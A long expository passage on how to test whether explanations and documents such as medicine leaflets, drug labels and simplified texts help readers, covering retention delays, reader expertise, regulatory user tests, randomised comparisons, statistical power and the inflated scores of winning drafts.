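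No formula can correct for a test that is much too easy or too hard. If nearly everyone scores 95% after reading either text, a ceiling effect hides the better text's advantage. A floor effect occurs when almost nobody can answer after reading either text, as often happens with far-transfer problems. In the Google trial, simplification tended to help more on questions that fewer than 40% of readers had answered correctly from the original text. The three largest improvements, of 38, 28 and 28 percentage points, were all on biomedical articles. A pilot can identify questions of medium difficulty, but a tester who drops every easy question may discard the ones about safety that all readers should get right.

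The pretest can change how people read. After trying to say what happens when a valve fails to close, a reader is likely to look for the answer. Lindsey Richland, Nate Kornell and Liche Kao found in 2009 that people remembered facts from a text better if they had first tried to answer questions about them, even when their answers were wrong. Participants in the science-news study had already seen the questions, so they all read with them in mind. This applied equally to articles, abstracts and posts, but it may have hidden how well a good explanation directs attention to what matters.

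Researchers can avoid the problem by leaving out the pretest and relying on random assignment to make the groups alike. Guidroz and colleagues did this, and also excluded people who reported an education in the subject of the texts. Researchers can also pretest only some of the participants in each group, as Richard Solomon proposed in 1949. They can then check whether the pretest affects which text works better, which they couldn't do if they pretested everyone or no one.

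### How the delay can reverse a verdict

Most tests of explanations take place within minutes of reading. Roediger and Karpicke's experiments show that such early tests can be misleading. In the first experiment, 120 students studied two passages for seven minutes each. They restudied one passage for another seven minutes and wrote down what they could remember of the other, without being able to check their answers. They took a final recall test five minutes, two days or a week later.

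In the second experiment, 180 students spent four periods on one passage. One group studied it in all four, another studied it three times and recalled it once, and a third studied it once and recalled it three times.

| Share of ideas recalled on the final test | After 5 minutes | After 2 days | After 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: studied twice | 81% | 54% | 42% |
| Experiment 1: studied once, recalled once | 75% | 68% | 56% |
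| Experiment 2: studied four times | 83% | not tested | 40% |
| Experiment 2: studied three times, recalled once | 78% | not tested | 56% |
| Experiment 2: studied once, recalled three times | 71% | not tested | 61% |

Students who restudied remembered more after five minutes, but those who practiced recall remembered more after two days and after a week. Students who studied the passage in all four periods read it about 14 times, compared with 3.4 times for those who studied it once and recalled it three times, yet they remembered much less of it a week later. They had also been more confident that they would remember it, with a rating of 4.8 on a seven-point scale, against 4.0 for the recall group.

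Roediger and Karpicke varied what students did with a passage, not how it was written, so their results do not prove that the ranking of two explanations would reverse after a week. But texts can also differ in what they have readers do. One author may state each conclusion, while another has readers work it out. The second author's readers might score lower on an immediate quiz but higher a week later.

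A test given straight after reading measures comprehension but not retention. Whether that is enough depends on how people will use the text. A patient can keep a leaflet and look up the dose each time. Someone learning first aid will have nothing to consult in an emergency, so a test after several months would be more informative than one after five minutes.

If the same people take an immediate test and then a delayed one, the first test gives them recall practice, so their later scores will reflect that practice as well as the text. Roediger and Karpicke assigned different students to each delay, which avoids this problem but requires more participants. Some people also do not come back for the delayed test, and if weaker readers drop out more often from one text's group, that text will look better than it is.

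### How the European Union tests medicine leaflets

Task success is the most direct measure of a manual or a leaflet, and some regulators already base approval partly on tests of it. Since 2005, EU law has required the leaflet in a new medicine's package to reflect consultations with the kinds of patients who will use it. The law doesn't prescribe a method, but the European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009) describes one in detail as an example.

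An interviewer meets participants one at a time, with a full-colour copy of the leaflet as it will appear in the package. The participants should resemble the patients who will take the medicine and include some who find written information difficult, but no doctors, nurses or pharmacists. The interviewer asks 12 to 15 questions aloud, in a different order from the leaflet and in different words, so that participants cannot answer just by matching phrases. For each question, participants find the relevant passage and then explain it in their own words. The interviewer watches how they search and notes where they get lost.

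The company starts with a pilot on three to six people. It then tests the leaflet on groups of ten, revising it as problems appear, until one group produces satisfactory results. Another ten people then read the final version. For every question, 90% of participants should be able to find the information, and 90% of those should show that they understand it. Multiplying the two gives 81%, which the Commission turns into 16 people out of 20. The 16 can be different people for each question, but a high score on one question cannot make up for a low score on another.

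This rule prevents a good average from hiding a dangerous failure. If 19 out of 20 people know what the medicine is for but only 12 know what to do after an overdose, the leaflet fails. It also helps the writer to score whether people find a passage separately from whether they understand it, because a passage that nobody finds may need a better heading, while one that people find but misread needs different wording.

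Sherwood, a product information assessor at Sweden's medicines agency, lists what users should do as "find, understand, act" in the presentation *User test*. In a test, acting usually means describing what one would do, but for medicines with complicated devices, the Commission encourages companies to have participants demonstrate the steps on a dummy container.

### What a passing leaflet may still lack

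Participants can give a correct answer and still not know what to do. Effortmark's *Usability as a legal requirement* describes a test of a leaflet for a medical cream. People easily found the instruction to keep the cream below 25°C, but didn't know whether that meant the fridge or an ordinary cupboard. Karel van der Waarde, a specialist in leaflet design whose talk prompted the article, objected that the tests concentrate on whether patients understand the information rather than whether they act on it appropriately. It would be better to ask participants where in their home they would keep the cream.

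The threshold of 16 out of 20 is also less demanding than it looks. With only 20 participants, a question that 70% of patients could answer would pass about one time in four. The company can also repeat the test until a group of ten does well and then count that group as half of the final 20, so only the last ten provide an independent check.

The same threshold applies to every question, whether a mistake would spoil a tube of cream or cause a fatal overdose. A failure rate of one in five may be tolerable for the first mistake but is hard to defend for the second, especially if millions of people take the medicine.

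Reaching a fixed target can also become the aim of a test. *Lesbarkeitsprüfungen von Packungsbeilagen*, a German review of the first three years under the new rules, found that interviews varied greatly in quality and that assessors paid too much attention to reaching set percentages. Its sample of test reports was not representative, so it does not show how common these faults were. The Commission does forbid easy or trivial questions asked only to ensure success.

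Pelizzari (2024), in *The Challenges for EU User Testing Policies for Patient Information Leaflets*, points out that companies may test their own leaflets and have wide discretion in choosing participants, who may therefore not represent the patients. The Commission also normally accepts a test in one language, so a company may test the English leaflet and then have it translated into Polish and Greek without testing the translations. Pelizzari reviewed rules and literature but did not test any leaflets, so the review does not measure how much these weaknesses harm patients.

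Some faults are beyond the writer's control. EU leaflets must follow a template with a fixed sequence of headings, and according to Effortmark, about 450 of the 1,600 words in a typical leaflet were prescribed. *How to Test Mandatory Text Templates* (Pander Maat, Lentz and Raynor, 2015) was the first study to test that template with users. It compared the template with an alternative and found that the alternative made information easier to find. A company whose participants got lost because of the official headings could have reported the problem but not fixed it.

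Participants in the test also open the leaflet because an interviewer asks them to, whereas many patients would not read it closely on their own. In a survey for the UK government's *The Role of Patient Information Leaflets*, only 69% of respondents said they would read in detail the section on how to take a new medicine. Diapharm's *The practical application of readability user tests*, an article from a consultancy, cites studies in which almost 30% of patients had at least once stopped taking a drug, or never started, because of the way its leaflet presented information. A list of side effects could put patients off in this way even if they understood it fully.

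Years of testing did not make the leaflets easy to read. RAPS's *European Commission Recommends Changes to SmPC* quotes the Commission's conclusion that the language in leaflets "is often too complex", which particularly disadvantages older people and those with low literacy. Still, the leaflets might have been worse without the tests. Van der Waarde, despite his criticisms, thought that testing had removed jargon and improved the leaflets.

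### Drug labels and mortgage forms in the United States

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a drug without a prescription usually has to show that people can use its label without a doctor's help. In a label comprehension study, participants read the label and answer questions about invented cases, such as whether a man with a stomach ulcer should take the painkiller for a headache. In 2010 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised companies to set a comprehension target for each important message before the study and to include people with limited literacy. It also tied the targets to the harm a misunderstanding could do, which addresses one objection to a uniform threshold.

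The FDA can also ask for evidence closer to real use. In a self-selection study, participants read the label and decide whether the drug is suitable for them, and researchers compare the decision with their medical history. In an actual-use study, participants can buy the drug and take it at home. The FDA repeatedly declined to approve non-prescription sales of lovastatin, a cholesterol drug, partly because too many people in such studies chose it when the label's criteria should have ruled them out. To apply a label to themselves, people need to know facts that an invented case would supply, such as their cholesterol level, and be willing to accept an unwelcome answer.

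The leaflet and label tests check whether a document is good enough without comparing it to another. US regulators did compare old and new documents when they redesigned mortgage forms. In a 2007 Federal Trade Commission study, borrowers answered 61% of questions about loan terms correctly with the forms then in use and 80% with a prototype. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later developed its own forms. In 2013 its contractor, Kleimann Communication Group, tested them against the existing ones with 858 consumers, and the bureau reported a 29% improvement in understanding.

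These comparisons are stronger evidence that the redesign helped than a pass mark for the new form alone, because they show how people managed with the old one. But even with the 2007 prototype, one answer in five was wrong, and some borrowers may have missed a cost that would have changed their choice of loan. Participants also had time to study the forms, with no broker urging them to sign. A borrower who first understands the charges when completing the purchase may have no time to find a cheaper loan.

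## Which readers take the test

The European Commission's procedure for testing leaflets excludes doctors, nurses and pharmacists, who might answer correctly without learning anything from the leaflet. When researchers compare two texts, the one that teaches beginners more may teach knowledgeable readers less, so they have to say which readers a text is better for.

### When a less explicit text teaches more

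The best-known evidence for such a reversal concerns cohesion, or how explicitly a text connects its words and ideas. A low-cohesion passage on the heart might say only that a valve leaks and the ventricle enlarges. A high-cohesion version, which most editors would prefer, would add that blood leaking back through the valve gives the ventricle more to pump, and that the extra volume gradually stretches it.

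In *Are Good Texts Always Better?*, McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues (1996) tested the preference for clearly structured, fuller explanations in two experiments. In the first, junior high school students read one of three versions of a biology text. They then wrote down what they remembered, answered written questions and sorted key words into groups, a task meant to show how they had organised the ideas. As an editor would expect, students did better with versions that had a clear overall structure and explained more.

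The second experiment used four versions of a text, combining high or low local cohesion with high or low global cohesion. *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition* (Long, Wilson and colleagues, 2006) describes how McNamara's group made such versions. To increase local cohesion, the group replaced pronouns with nouns, linked new concepts to familiar ones and changed words so that neighbouring sentences shared more terms. To increase global cohesion, it added headings and statements that tied each paragraph to the overall topic.

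Students who knew little about the subject benefited from a cohesive text, but students who knew more benefited from the least cohesive one. This pattern, now called the reverse cohesion effect, depended on the kind of question. Free recall and questions about stated facts mainly measured what Kintsch called the textbase. The more knowledgeable students did better with the least cohesive text mainly on inference questions, problem-solving questions and the sorting task, all of which required a mental model of the subject. A researcher who tested only beginners, or asked only about stated facts, could easily have missed the effect.

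McNamara and her co-authors attribute the effect to the work readers do. A nurse who reads that a valve leaks and the ventricle enlarges has to recall why one leads to the other, which connects the text to what she already knows. If the text supplies the connection, she can read on without thinking about it. A beginner whose text leaves out the connection has nothing to recall and is left with two unrelated facts.

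Ozuru, Briner and colleagues (2010) found some support for this account in *Contributions of Self-Explanation to Comprehension of High- and Low-Cohesion Texts*, in which readers explained a text to themselves. The quality of the explanations was generally more closely related to comprehension when the text had fewer links between sentences, even after the researchers controlled for topic knowledge. The result is a correlation, so people who explained well may simply have been better readers.

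### How dependable the reversal is

Long and colleagues cautioned that the data had "not been unambiguously" in favour of the claim. McNamara and her co-authors published two papers on it in 1996, which reported three different patterns on measures of deeper understanding. In some comparisons, cohesion had no effect. In others, the less explicit text helped knowledgeable readers and made no difference to the rest. Only one paper reported the third pattern, a full reversal in which each group did better with a different text, and it also included comparisons that showed no effect.

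Long and colleagues tested whether cohesion and knowledge of the series interact in memory for stories, using plot summaries of *Star Trek* episodes. The less explicit versions might call one character Geordi, LaForge and the chief engineer without stating that these were the same person. The interaction affected how often students vividly recollected a sentence, but not whether it merely seemed familiar. This is further evidence that the effect of cohesion depends on the reader, though recognising a sentence is very different from understanding an explanation.

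In 2007, Tenaha O'Reilly and Danielle McNamara narrowed the claim. They gave 143 college students a high- or low-cohesion text and measured both their knowledge and their reading skill. The low-cohesion text helped only knowledgeable students who were less skilled readers. Skilled readers with the same knowledge did better with the high-cohesion text, perhaps because they think actively about whatever they read without needing gaps to prompt them. The interaction between cohesion and knowledge appeared only on questions about stated content, whereas the 1996 paper had found the benefit mainly on deeper questions.

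McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues, including McNamara, found no reversal in a much larger study, described in a preliminary report, *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect* (2020). They randomly assigned 511 high school students to high- or low-cohesion versions of a reading test. Students averaged 46.1% with high cohesion and 45.3% with low on a test about ecosystems, and 33.9% and 34.4% on one about women's suffrage. Prior knowledge strongly predicted scores but did not significantly change the effect of cohesion on either test.

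McCarthy and colleagues suggest that their changes to the texts may have had little bearing on the test questions, and that guidance built into the test may have made up for missing links. They had also mostly added or removed connecting words and shared vocabulary, and readers can supply a missing "therefore" more easily than a missing cause. McNamara, Ozuru and Floyd (2011), in *Comprehension challenges in the fourth grade*, similarly concluded that adding such links without explanatory information would probably not be enough to help young readers with difficult texts.

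The reversal is therefore something to test for, not a reason to write less clearly for experts. Readers with more knowledge or skill can also benefit more from a version that seems easier. In Chapman and Liu's study of the mammogram problem, the version with counts looks easier, but it mainly helped students who were already good with numbers.

### Guidance that experts do not need

Research on teaching methods has found a broader version of the same pattern, called the expertise reversal effect. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews evidence that methods that help beginners can lose their advantage, or even do harm, as learners gain knowledge.

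Kalyuga explains why guidance affects beginners and experts differently by the limits of working memory, the small amount of new information a person can consciously handle at once. Beginners face many unfamiliar elements, and without guidance they use up their capacity searching for a way to proceed. Experts have organised knowledge that lets them treat many elements as one. If a text explains what they already know, they have to match the explanation against their own understanding, which leaves less capacity for learning anything new. For example, a beginner may need written notes on a diagram of the heart, while someone who can read the diagram alone may do better without them.

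This differs from McNamara's explanation, in which explicit text requires too little effort from knowledgeable readers. In Kalyuga's account, these readers spend effort on redundant material. If experts are reading too passively, a writer could keep the full explanation and ask them to predict what happens next. If the problem is redundant material, the writer should cut it or make it easy to skip.

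Kalyuga uses "expertise" to mean skill at a specific class of tasks, so even a preschool child can be an expert at certain kinds of paper folding. By this definition, a gynaecologist may be an expert on breast cancer but a novice at calculating the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has it. A reader's job title or degree is therefore a poor guide to which text they need.

According to Kalyuga, a learning task should present challenges just above the learner's current level. Wolfe, Schreiner and colleagues (1998), in *Learning from text*, examined a similar idea about reading. They tested participants' knowledge of the heart and circulation, gave each person one of four texts ranging from elementary to medical school level, and then repeated the tests. Participants learned most from texts that were neither too easy nor too difficult for them.

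Wolfe and colleagues also tried to predict the best match automatically with latent semantic analysis. *An Introduction to Latent Semantic Analysis* (Landauer, Foltz and Laham, 1998) describes this method as a way to estimate how similar words and passages are in meaning from a large collection of text. The method compared what each participant wrote before reading with each of the four texts, and it predicted learning about as well as a conventional knowledge test did. The researchers calculated that participants would have learned significantly more if each had received the text best suited to them.

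A ceiling effect may explain why knowledgeable participants gained little from the easiest texts, but it doesn't explain why beginners learned little from the hardest ones, because beginners had the most room to improve.

### Explanations written for three levels of education

Language models make it easy to write a separate explanation for each kind of reader, but in the ELI-Why study described earlier, GPT-4's explanations matched the intended level (elementary, high school or graduate) only about half the time. Joshi and colleagues based that figure on 400 of their "why" questions. Three people judged the level of each explanation without knowing the intended one, and the researchers used the majority judgment.

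Raters placed most of the GPT-4 explanations at high school level. The model's explanations averaged 4.6 sentences for elementary readers and 8.5 for graduates, and it used more uncommon words at higher levels. But readability scores for the three levels overlapped heavily, mostly between high school and college. A longer explanation with harder vocabulary is not necessarily more useful to an expert.

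To get the learners' view, Joshi and colleagues recruited adults whose highest qualification was from elementary or high school, and others with a graduate degree in physics or psychology. Each participant first saw an explanation at a randomly chosen level and said whether it introduced a new concept. Participants who found no new concept received the next harder version. The others said whether the concept connected to something they already knew, and received the next easier version if it did not. An explanation counted as informative if it was both new and connected.

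Among physics graduates, explanations were both informative and at the graduate level in only 19% of cases. Across all groups, the explanations the researchers picked from the web were about 20% more informative, in relative terms, than GPT-4's. Newer models may adapt better to their readers.

The study collected judgments rather than test scores. It also grouped readers by education, but a physics graduate may know very little about why countries have flags. To measure whether tailoring improves learning, researchers could first test readers on the topic and group them by low, medium and high scores, then randomly assign the three versions within each group. If the tailoring worked, each group would gain most from the version written for it.

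### How the mix of readers decides the winner

Reporting only an overall average can hide the fact that novices and experts do better with different texts. In an invented example, text A explains every step of how a leaking valve damages the heart, and text B leaves out the steps a trained reader could supply. Novices answer 60% of the questions correctly after text A and 40% after text B. Experts score 70% after text A and 80% after text B.

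| Readers tested | Text A | Text B | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices only | 60% | 40% | A |
| Experts only | 70% | 80% | B |
| Half novices, half experts | 65% | 60% | A |
| One-third novices, two-thirds experts | 66.7% | 66.7% | Neither |
| One-fifth novices, four-fifths experts | 68% | 72% | B |

Even in perfectly run experiments, a researcher who recruited in a hospital waiting room might test mostly novices and choose text A, while one who recruited nursing students might choose text B. Random assignment would give each text a similar mix of readers but would not make that mix resemble the intended audience.

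The tipping point depends on the size of the two advantages. If text A leads by *a* points among novices and text B leads by *b* points among experts, text A has the higher average whenever the share of novices is greater than

*b* / (*a* + *b*)

The averages for the two texts are equal when novices make up 10 / (20 + 10), or one-third, of the readers. A researcher who compared only the averages would then conclude that the choice of text made no difference, even though it makes a difference of 20 points for novices.

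Separate results for each group also let a researcher correct for an unrepresentative sample, which is impossible with the overall averages alone. Suppose novices were one-fifth of the people tested but will make up four-fifths of the text's readers. Weighting the groups by their share of the real audience gives text A an average of 62% and text B 48%, which reverses the ranking in the last row of the table.

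Publishing both texts may be better than choosing one. With equal numbers of novices and experts, giving each group the text that works better for it would produce an average of 70%, higher than with either text alone. This works only if readers can tell which version they need, or if someone can test them first.

### Choosing and describing the readers

Researchers should decide who the readers will be before the test, and report the results by prior knowledge. A researcher who divides the readers after seeing their scores can try several dividing lines, and one of them may produce an apparent reversal by chance. The choice of readers should depend on how people will use the text. A test of a leaflet for all patients needs readers who know little about the disease, even if they are harder to recruit than students.

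Researchers should measure knowledge of the topic directly. In McCarthy and colleagues' ecosystems test, questions that required students to apply what they knew predicted comprehension better than questions on basic facts or vocabulary. Researchers can avoid drawing attention to the answers by asking about background the final quiz does not cover, such as what a ventricle does. O'Reilly and McNamara's results are a good reason to measure reading skill too.

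Researchers who use labels such as "novice" and "expert" should report what each group could answer before reading, because the high-knowledge students in one experiment may know much less than the beginners in another. Where possible, they should also show how the difference in results between texts changes across the whole range of prior knowledge, since readers just above and just below a cutoff may know almost the same amount.

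To claim that the better text depends on the reader, a researcher has to compare the difference between the texts among novices with the difference among experts. In the invented example, novices score 20 points higher with text A than with the other text, and experts score 10 points lower, so the two differences are 30 points apart. A significant difference among novices and none among experts is not enough, because the experts' result might be non-significant only because fewer experts took the test.

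## Randomised comparisons of two texts, their noise and their cost

To test whether a revision helps, researchers usually assign each reader at random to the original or the revision. The two groups will still differ somewhat by chance, so researchers can tell which text is better only if the difference between the texts' effects is large enough to distinguish from that chance variation.

### Experiments that rewrote a text

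Britton and Gülgöz (1991), in *Using Kintsch's Computational Model to Improve Instructional Text*, used Kintsch's model of reading to find every place in a 1,000-word text where a reader had to infer a connection, then repaired each one. In the heart passage, for example, a reader who meets "these chambers" after a sentence about atria and ventricles has to work out which chambers the writer means, and a reviser could name them. In an experiment with 170 undergraduates, free recall was much higher for the revised text than for the original.

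Britton and Gülgöz also measured how people related the text's main ideas to one another. They compared the answers of US Air Force recruits with those of the text's author and seven experts on the subject. The correlation with the author and experts was above 0.5 for recruits who had read the revision and 0.1 for those who had read the original. The revision apparently conveyed the author's meaning better than the original did. In *Shifting Novices' Mental Representations of Texts Toward Experts'*, Britton and Tidwell (1991) describe a comparison that also used seven experts, with 83 recruits in two groups. It may well be the same comparison, so it adds little independent support.

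The number of missing connections may also predict how much readers remember. A list of Britton's publications at the University of Georgia summarises a 1990 chapter in which the number of inferences a text required correlated at −0.89 with retention. The correlation alone doesn't show that repairing a text helps, but the experiment does. Texts that require many inferences may also cover harder subjects. *Revising Social Studies Text from a Text-Processing Perspective* (Beck, 1991) reports a similar benefit for younger readers. Fifth-grade students recalled more and answered more questions correctly after reading revised texts than after reading the originals.

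Michael Graves and Wayne Slater wanted to know whether professional writers would revise texts better than researchers who followed a theory of reading. They gave the same passages from a US history textbook to three pairs of revisers: two text linguists, two college composition teachers, and a writer and an editor who had both worked for Time-Life. Each pair had to make the passages more readable, understandable and memorable. High school students then read the passages and wrote down what they remembered.

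According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A revealing experiment in revamping 'dry and boring' textbooks*, students remembered about 2% more from the linguists' revision than from the original, 2% less from the composition teachers' revision, and 40% more from the magazine staff's. The linguists simplified and smoothed the text, and the composition teachers reorganised it and added subheadings. The magazine staff thought the original was too vague about interesting things and too specific about uninteresting ones. They made larger changes, including explanations of why and how particular events mattered.

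The 40% figure is weaker evidence for magazine writing than it seems. Each profession had only two representatives, so the result may reflect those people's talent rather than their training. The magazine staff also changed what the passage was about, so students may have recalled more ideas because the new ones were easier to remember, even if they learned no more of what the textbook was supposed to teach. Accounts of the design also differ. In the newspaper's account, students read both versions, which would have given them extra practice, while *Good Writing is Memorable* (2010) quotes a speech in which separate groups read the original and the revision.

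The speaker, publishing executive Marjorie Scardino, also claimed that the basic results were the same when the academics revised the passages again after learning what the successful versions were like. But when Thomas Duffy and his co-authors tried to reproduce the finding in 1989, they found no comparable advantage for the magazine staff's text. Graves and Slater had told the newspaper that their study was far from a scientific test.

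A revision method is easier to test when its author can state it, because other researchers can then apply it to new texts. They can look for missing connections and repair them, as Britton and Gülgöz did. Applying "write like a magazine editor" requires hiring an editor, and a different editor may get a different result.

### Google's trial of simplified texts

The largest recent experiment of this kind is the Google trial by Guidroz and colleagues. They used 31 excerpts on six subjects and wrote two questions about each original before seeing its simplified version, so they could not choose questions that the simplified version answered well. They had built the simplifier by revising its instructions 824 times to improve automatic scores for readability and accuracy. They did not use readers' test scores in that process, so the trial tested the simplifier on a measure they had not tuned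 it to improve.

Within each subject, Guidroz and colleagues randomly assigned participants to six groups. Three groups could look back at the text while answering (open book) and three could not (closed book). In each set of three, one group received the original, one the simplified version and one both. The scores quoted earlier, 44.3% for the original and 48.2% for the simplified version, come from the two open-book groups that received a single version. The data are reasonably compatible with a difference of 1.6 to 6.3 percentage points (the 95% confidence interval). The simplified version's advantage was about the same in the closed-book groups.

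Simplification helped far more in some subjects than in others.

| Subject | Texts | Participants | Open-book gain from simplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical articles | 5 | 783 | 14.6 |
| Finance | 7 | 772 | 5.5 |
| Aerospace and computer science | 4 | 817 | 3.8 |
| Law | 5 | 806 | 3.5 |
| Biology, and literature and philosophy | 10 | 1,635 | about −2 on average |

The last figure is an estimate of the average gain in the remaining subjects, calculated from the overall gain of 3.9 points by assuming that each subject counted in proportion to its participants. By the same calculation, five biomedical texts accounted for about three-fifths of the overall gain, and without them it would have been 1.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Guidroz and colleagues describe the gains in law, finance and technology as significant, but if the intervals for those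 gains were about as wide as the biomedical one, which ran from 8.7 to 20.6 points, each would include zero.

The participants in the table add up to 4,813, but the reported total for the trial is 4,563. The 49,582 answers that Guidroz and colleagues report also fit the larger number. Some people may have taken part in more than one subject, which would have little effect on the comparison.

In the trial's three pilots, Guidroz and colleagues also found that people could answer from their own expertise, so they screened out those educated in the subject. Finding suitable texts and writing questions took so much manual work that they recruited more participants instead of preparing more texts and questions.

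The participants were paid survey takers, not people looking for the information, and Guidroz and colleagues think this probably lowered scores in every group. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair, but a patient reading about her own disease might gain more from simplification than a bored participant does, or might gain less because she manages to work through the original. Simplification also raised participants' confidence, even in some subject areas where accuracy improved little.

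### How many readers a comparison needs

The number of readers depends mainly on the effect size d, the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If each group has n readers and scores have standard deviation s, the standard error of the difference, or its typical chance error, is

s × √(2 / n)

A true difference of d standard deviations is therefore d × √(n / 2) standard errors from zero.

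Researchers usually call a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, chance would push the measured one below the threshold half the time. To succeed in 80% of experiments, a probability called 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. This gives

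d × √(n / 2) = 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80

n = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 400 readers per text. The number of readers needed quadruples when the effect halves, so detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,600 per text.

Guidroz and colleagues give their result in percentage points, but the confidence interval contains enough information to estimate d. The interval is 4.7 points wide, so its half-width is 2.35 points and the standard error is 2.35 / 1.96, or about 1.2 points. With about 760 readers in each group, the standard deviation of scores must have been

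1.2 / √(2 / 760) ≈ 23 points

The effect size was therefore about 3.9 / 23, or 0.17. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a simplified text did better than about 57% of those who read the original. For the biomedical texts, the same method gives an effect of about 0.6.

A trial designed to detect an effect of 0.17 would need about 550 readers per text version, or 1,100 altogether. Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, has recommended paying them at least $12 an hour in recent years. At that rate, a reader who takes 15 minutes earns $3, and a platform fee of one-third of that pay brings the cost to $4 per reader.

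| True effect size | Readers per version | Readers in total | Cost at $4 per reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 128 | about $500 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 800 | $3,200 |
| 0.17 | 550 | 1,100 | $4,400 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 3,200 | $12,800 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 12,800 | $51,200 |

A company deciding how to write a leaflet for a million patients could easily justify spending $4,400 on a comparison. A developer who wanted 10,000 such comparisons to train a writing model would have to pay $44 million. This cost explains the interest in simulated readers, which are language models that take the test far more cheaply. The developer would often be comparing two good drafts, where the effect might well be closer to 0.05 than to 0.17.

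The prices also leave out the work of writing and checking questions. Readers who are hard to find, such as cardiologists or people newly diagnosed with a disease, would cost much more than $4 each. A five-minute retention test a week later would also add to the cost. If a quarter of the readers dropped out before it, a researcher would have to start with nearly 1,500 people to get 1,100 complete results, and the total would rise to about $7,300.

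### Longer tests and unusual readers

Two questions per reader are too few to compare a single pair of texts efficiently. A reader's score varies partly because people differ in ability, and partly because a person of given ability may get any particular question right or wrong. Asking more questions averages out the second kind of variation, but not the first. If ability has a standard deviation of 18 points and each answer adds random variation of 46 points, the standard deviation of scores on a test of q questions is

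√(18² + 46² / q)

These values are rough estimates, chosen to match the Google trial, in which each participant answered about ten questions. They show how many readers a researcher would need to detect the same 3.9-point gain with shorter or longer tests.

| Questions per reader | Standard deviation of scores | Readers per version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 points | 1,450 |
| 10 | 23 points | 560 |
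| 20 | 21 points | 450 |
| 40 | 19 points | 400 |

Lengthening a test from two questions to ten cuts the number of readers needed by more than half, but going from 20 to 40 reduces it only slightly and may tire readers enough to make their answers worse. Researchers can get enough questions by asking each reader about several texts, as Guidroz and colleagues did, but the result is then an average over those texts and doesn't show how any one of them performed.

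A few unusual readers can also strongly affect an average. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied a university economics course in which one half came with AI-generated podcasts, questions and study guides that a tutor had checked. They compared marks on the two halves with marks from the previous year, when neither half had the materials. The materials were associated with an average advantage of 2.34 marks out of 50, about three-quarters of which came from the lowest-scoring fifth of students. When Dang and Nguyen removed the lowest-scoring students from the earlier year, the average advantage was no longer robust. The materials were also associated with a reduction of 24.7 percentage points in the share of marks below an important grade boundary, and this result remained robust under the same check.

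Each year had 85 students, who were not randomly assigned, so the two years may have differed in ability. Students may also have moved their revision time to the half of the course that had new materials, which would have raised their mark for that half and lowered the other. An experimenter who expects a text mainly to help weak readers should plan to measure the share who reach a useful level of understanding, as well as the average.

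### Why more readers cannot make up for few texts

In the Google trial, simplification raised accuracy by 38 points on one question, while accuracy fell on some others. Another 31 texts, or another 62 questions, could therefore have given a larger or smaller overall gain. Guidroz and colleagues calculated each participant's score and compared the groups with the equivalent of a t-test, a standard test for the difference between two averages. Their interval reflects chance differences between readers but doesn't account for variation between texts or questions.

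The psychologist Herbert Clark criticised this kind of analysis in 1973. Researchers studying language processing often tested many participants on a few words and then drew conclusions about language in general. Clark argued that the words were also a sample, so the analysis had to allow for differences between words as well as between participants. He called the mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". In an experiment on explanations, the texts are a sample in the same way.

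Suppose the researcher has k pairs of texts, each with an original and a rewrite, and asks q questions about each pair. The rewrite's true advantage varies from pair to pair with standard deviation *t*, and from question to question within a pair with standard deviation *u*. If n readers see each version, the standard error of the average advantage is approximately

√(*t*² / k + *u*² / (kq) + 2s² / n)

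Recruiting more readers shrinks only the last term. With a million readers, the researcher would know almost exactly how much the rewrites helped on these texts and questions, but not how much rewriting helps in general.

Suppose the advantage varies by 8 points between texts and by 12 points between questions on the same text. These values are invented, but variation of that size is plausible when the gain is 28 to 38 points on some questions and negative on others. With the 31 texts and two questions per text in the Google trial, the first two terms alone give a standard error of 2.1 points. Adding the readers' 1.2 points gives 2.4, and the interval for a gain of 3.9 points would then run from about −1 to 9. The interval would just include zero even with unlimited readers. With 100 texts and the same number of readers, the standard error would fall to about 1.7 points and the gain would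 be significant.

The narrower interval is still correct for someone who cares only about those 31 texts. A publisher with two versions of one leaflet can ignore variation between texts, having no others to generalise to, but must still account for variation between questions. If that variation were 12 points, the estimated advantage would have an error of 8.5 points with two questions, no matter how many people read the leaflet, and 2.7 points with 20.

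In 2014, Jacob Westfall, David Kenny and Charles Judd calculated that in experiments that sample both people and materials, power levels off as the number of participants grows, and with few materials it can level off well below 100%. They therefore advised using more materials, which takes longer than adding participants. Recruiting another hundred readers online takes an afternoon, while preparing another pair of texts with good questions may take days.

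An experiment that compares groups of writers samples writers as well as readers. The experiment by Graves and Slater had hundreds of readers but only two writers from each profession. A stronger test of whether magazine editors write more memorable textbooks would use perhaps 20 editors and 20 linguists, each revising a few passages, with far fewer readers for each revision. Similarly, a comparison of two AI models should have each model explain many topics, not just one.

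### The inflated score of a winner

If a writer tests many drafts and publishes the one with the highest score, that score will usually overstate the draft's quality. A draft can come first because it is good, because it happened to get good readers, or both.

The effect can be as large as the real differences between texts. Suppose ten drafts are equally good, and 100 people read each one. If scores have a standard deviation of 23 points, each draft's average has a standard error of 2.3 points. The highest of the ten averages will typically be about 1.5 standard errors, or 3.5 points, above the true average. A researcher who reported that score would appear to have found an improvement almost as large as the one in the Google trial.

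A similar bias affects comparisons of just two texts if only significant results get published. With 100 readers per text, the difference has to reach about 6.4 points to be significant. If the true advantage is 4 points, every experiment that finds a significant advantage for the better text overestimates it. This may partly explain why the 40% improvement in the history textbook experiment was hard to reproduce.

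Testing the winning draft again with new readers, and reporting only the second result, fixes both problems. New questions also help, since the first set may have happened to suit that draft. Guidroz and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing their simplifier on automatic scores before any participant took the test.

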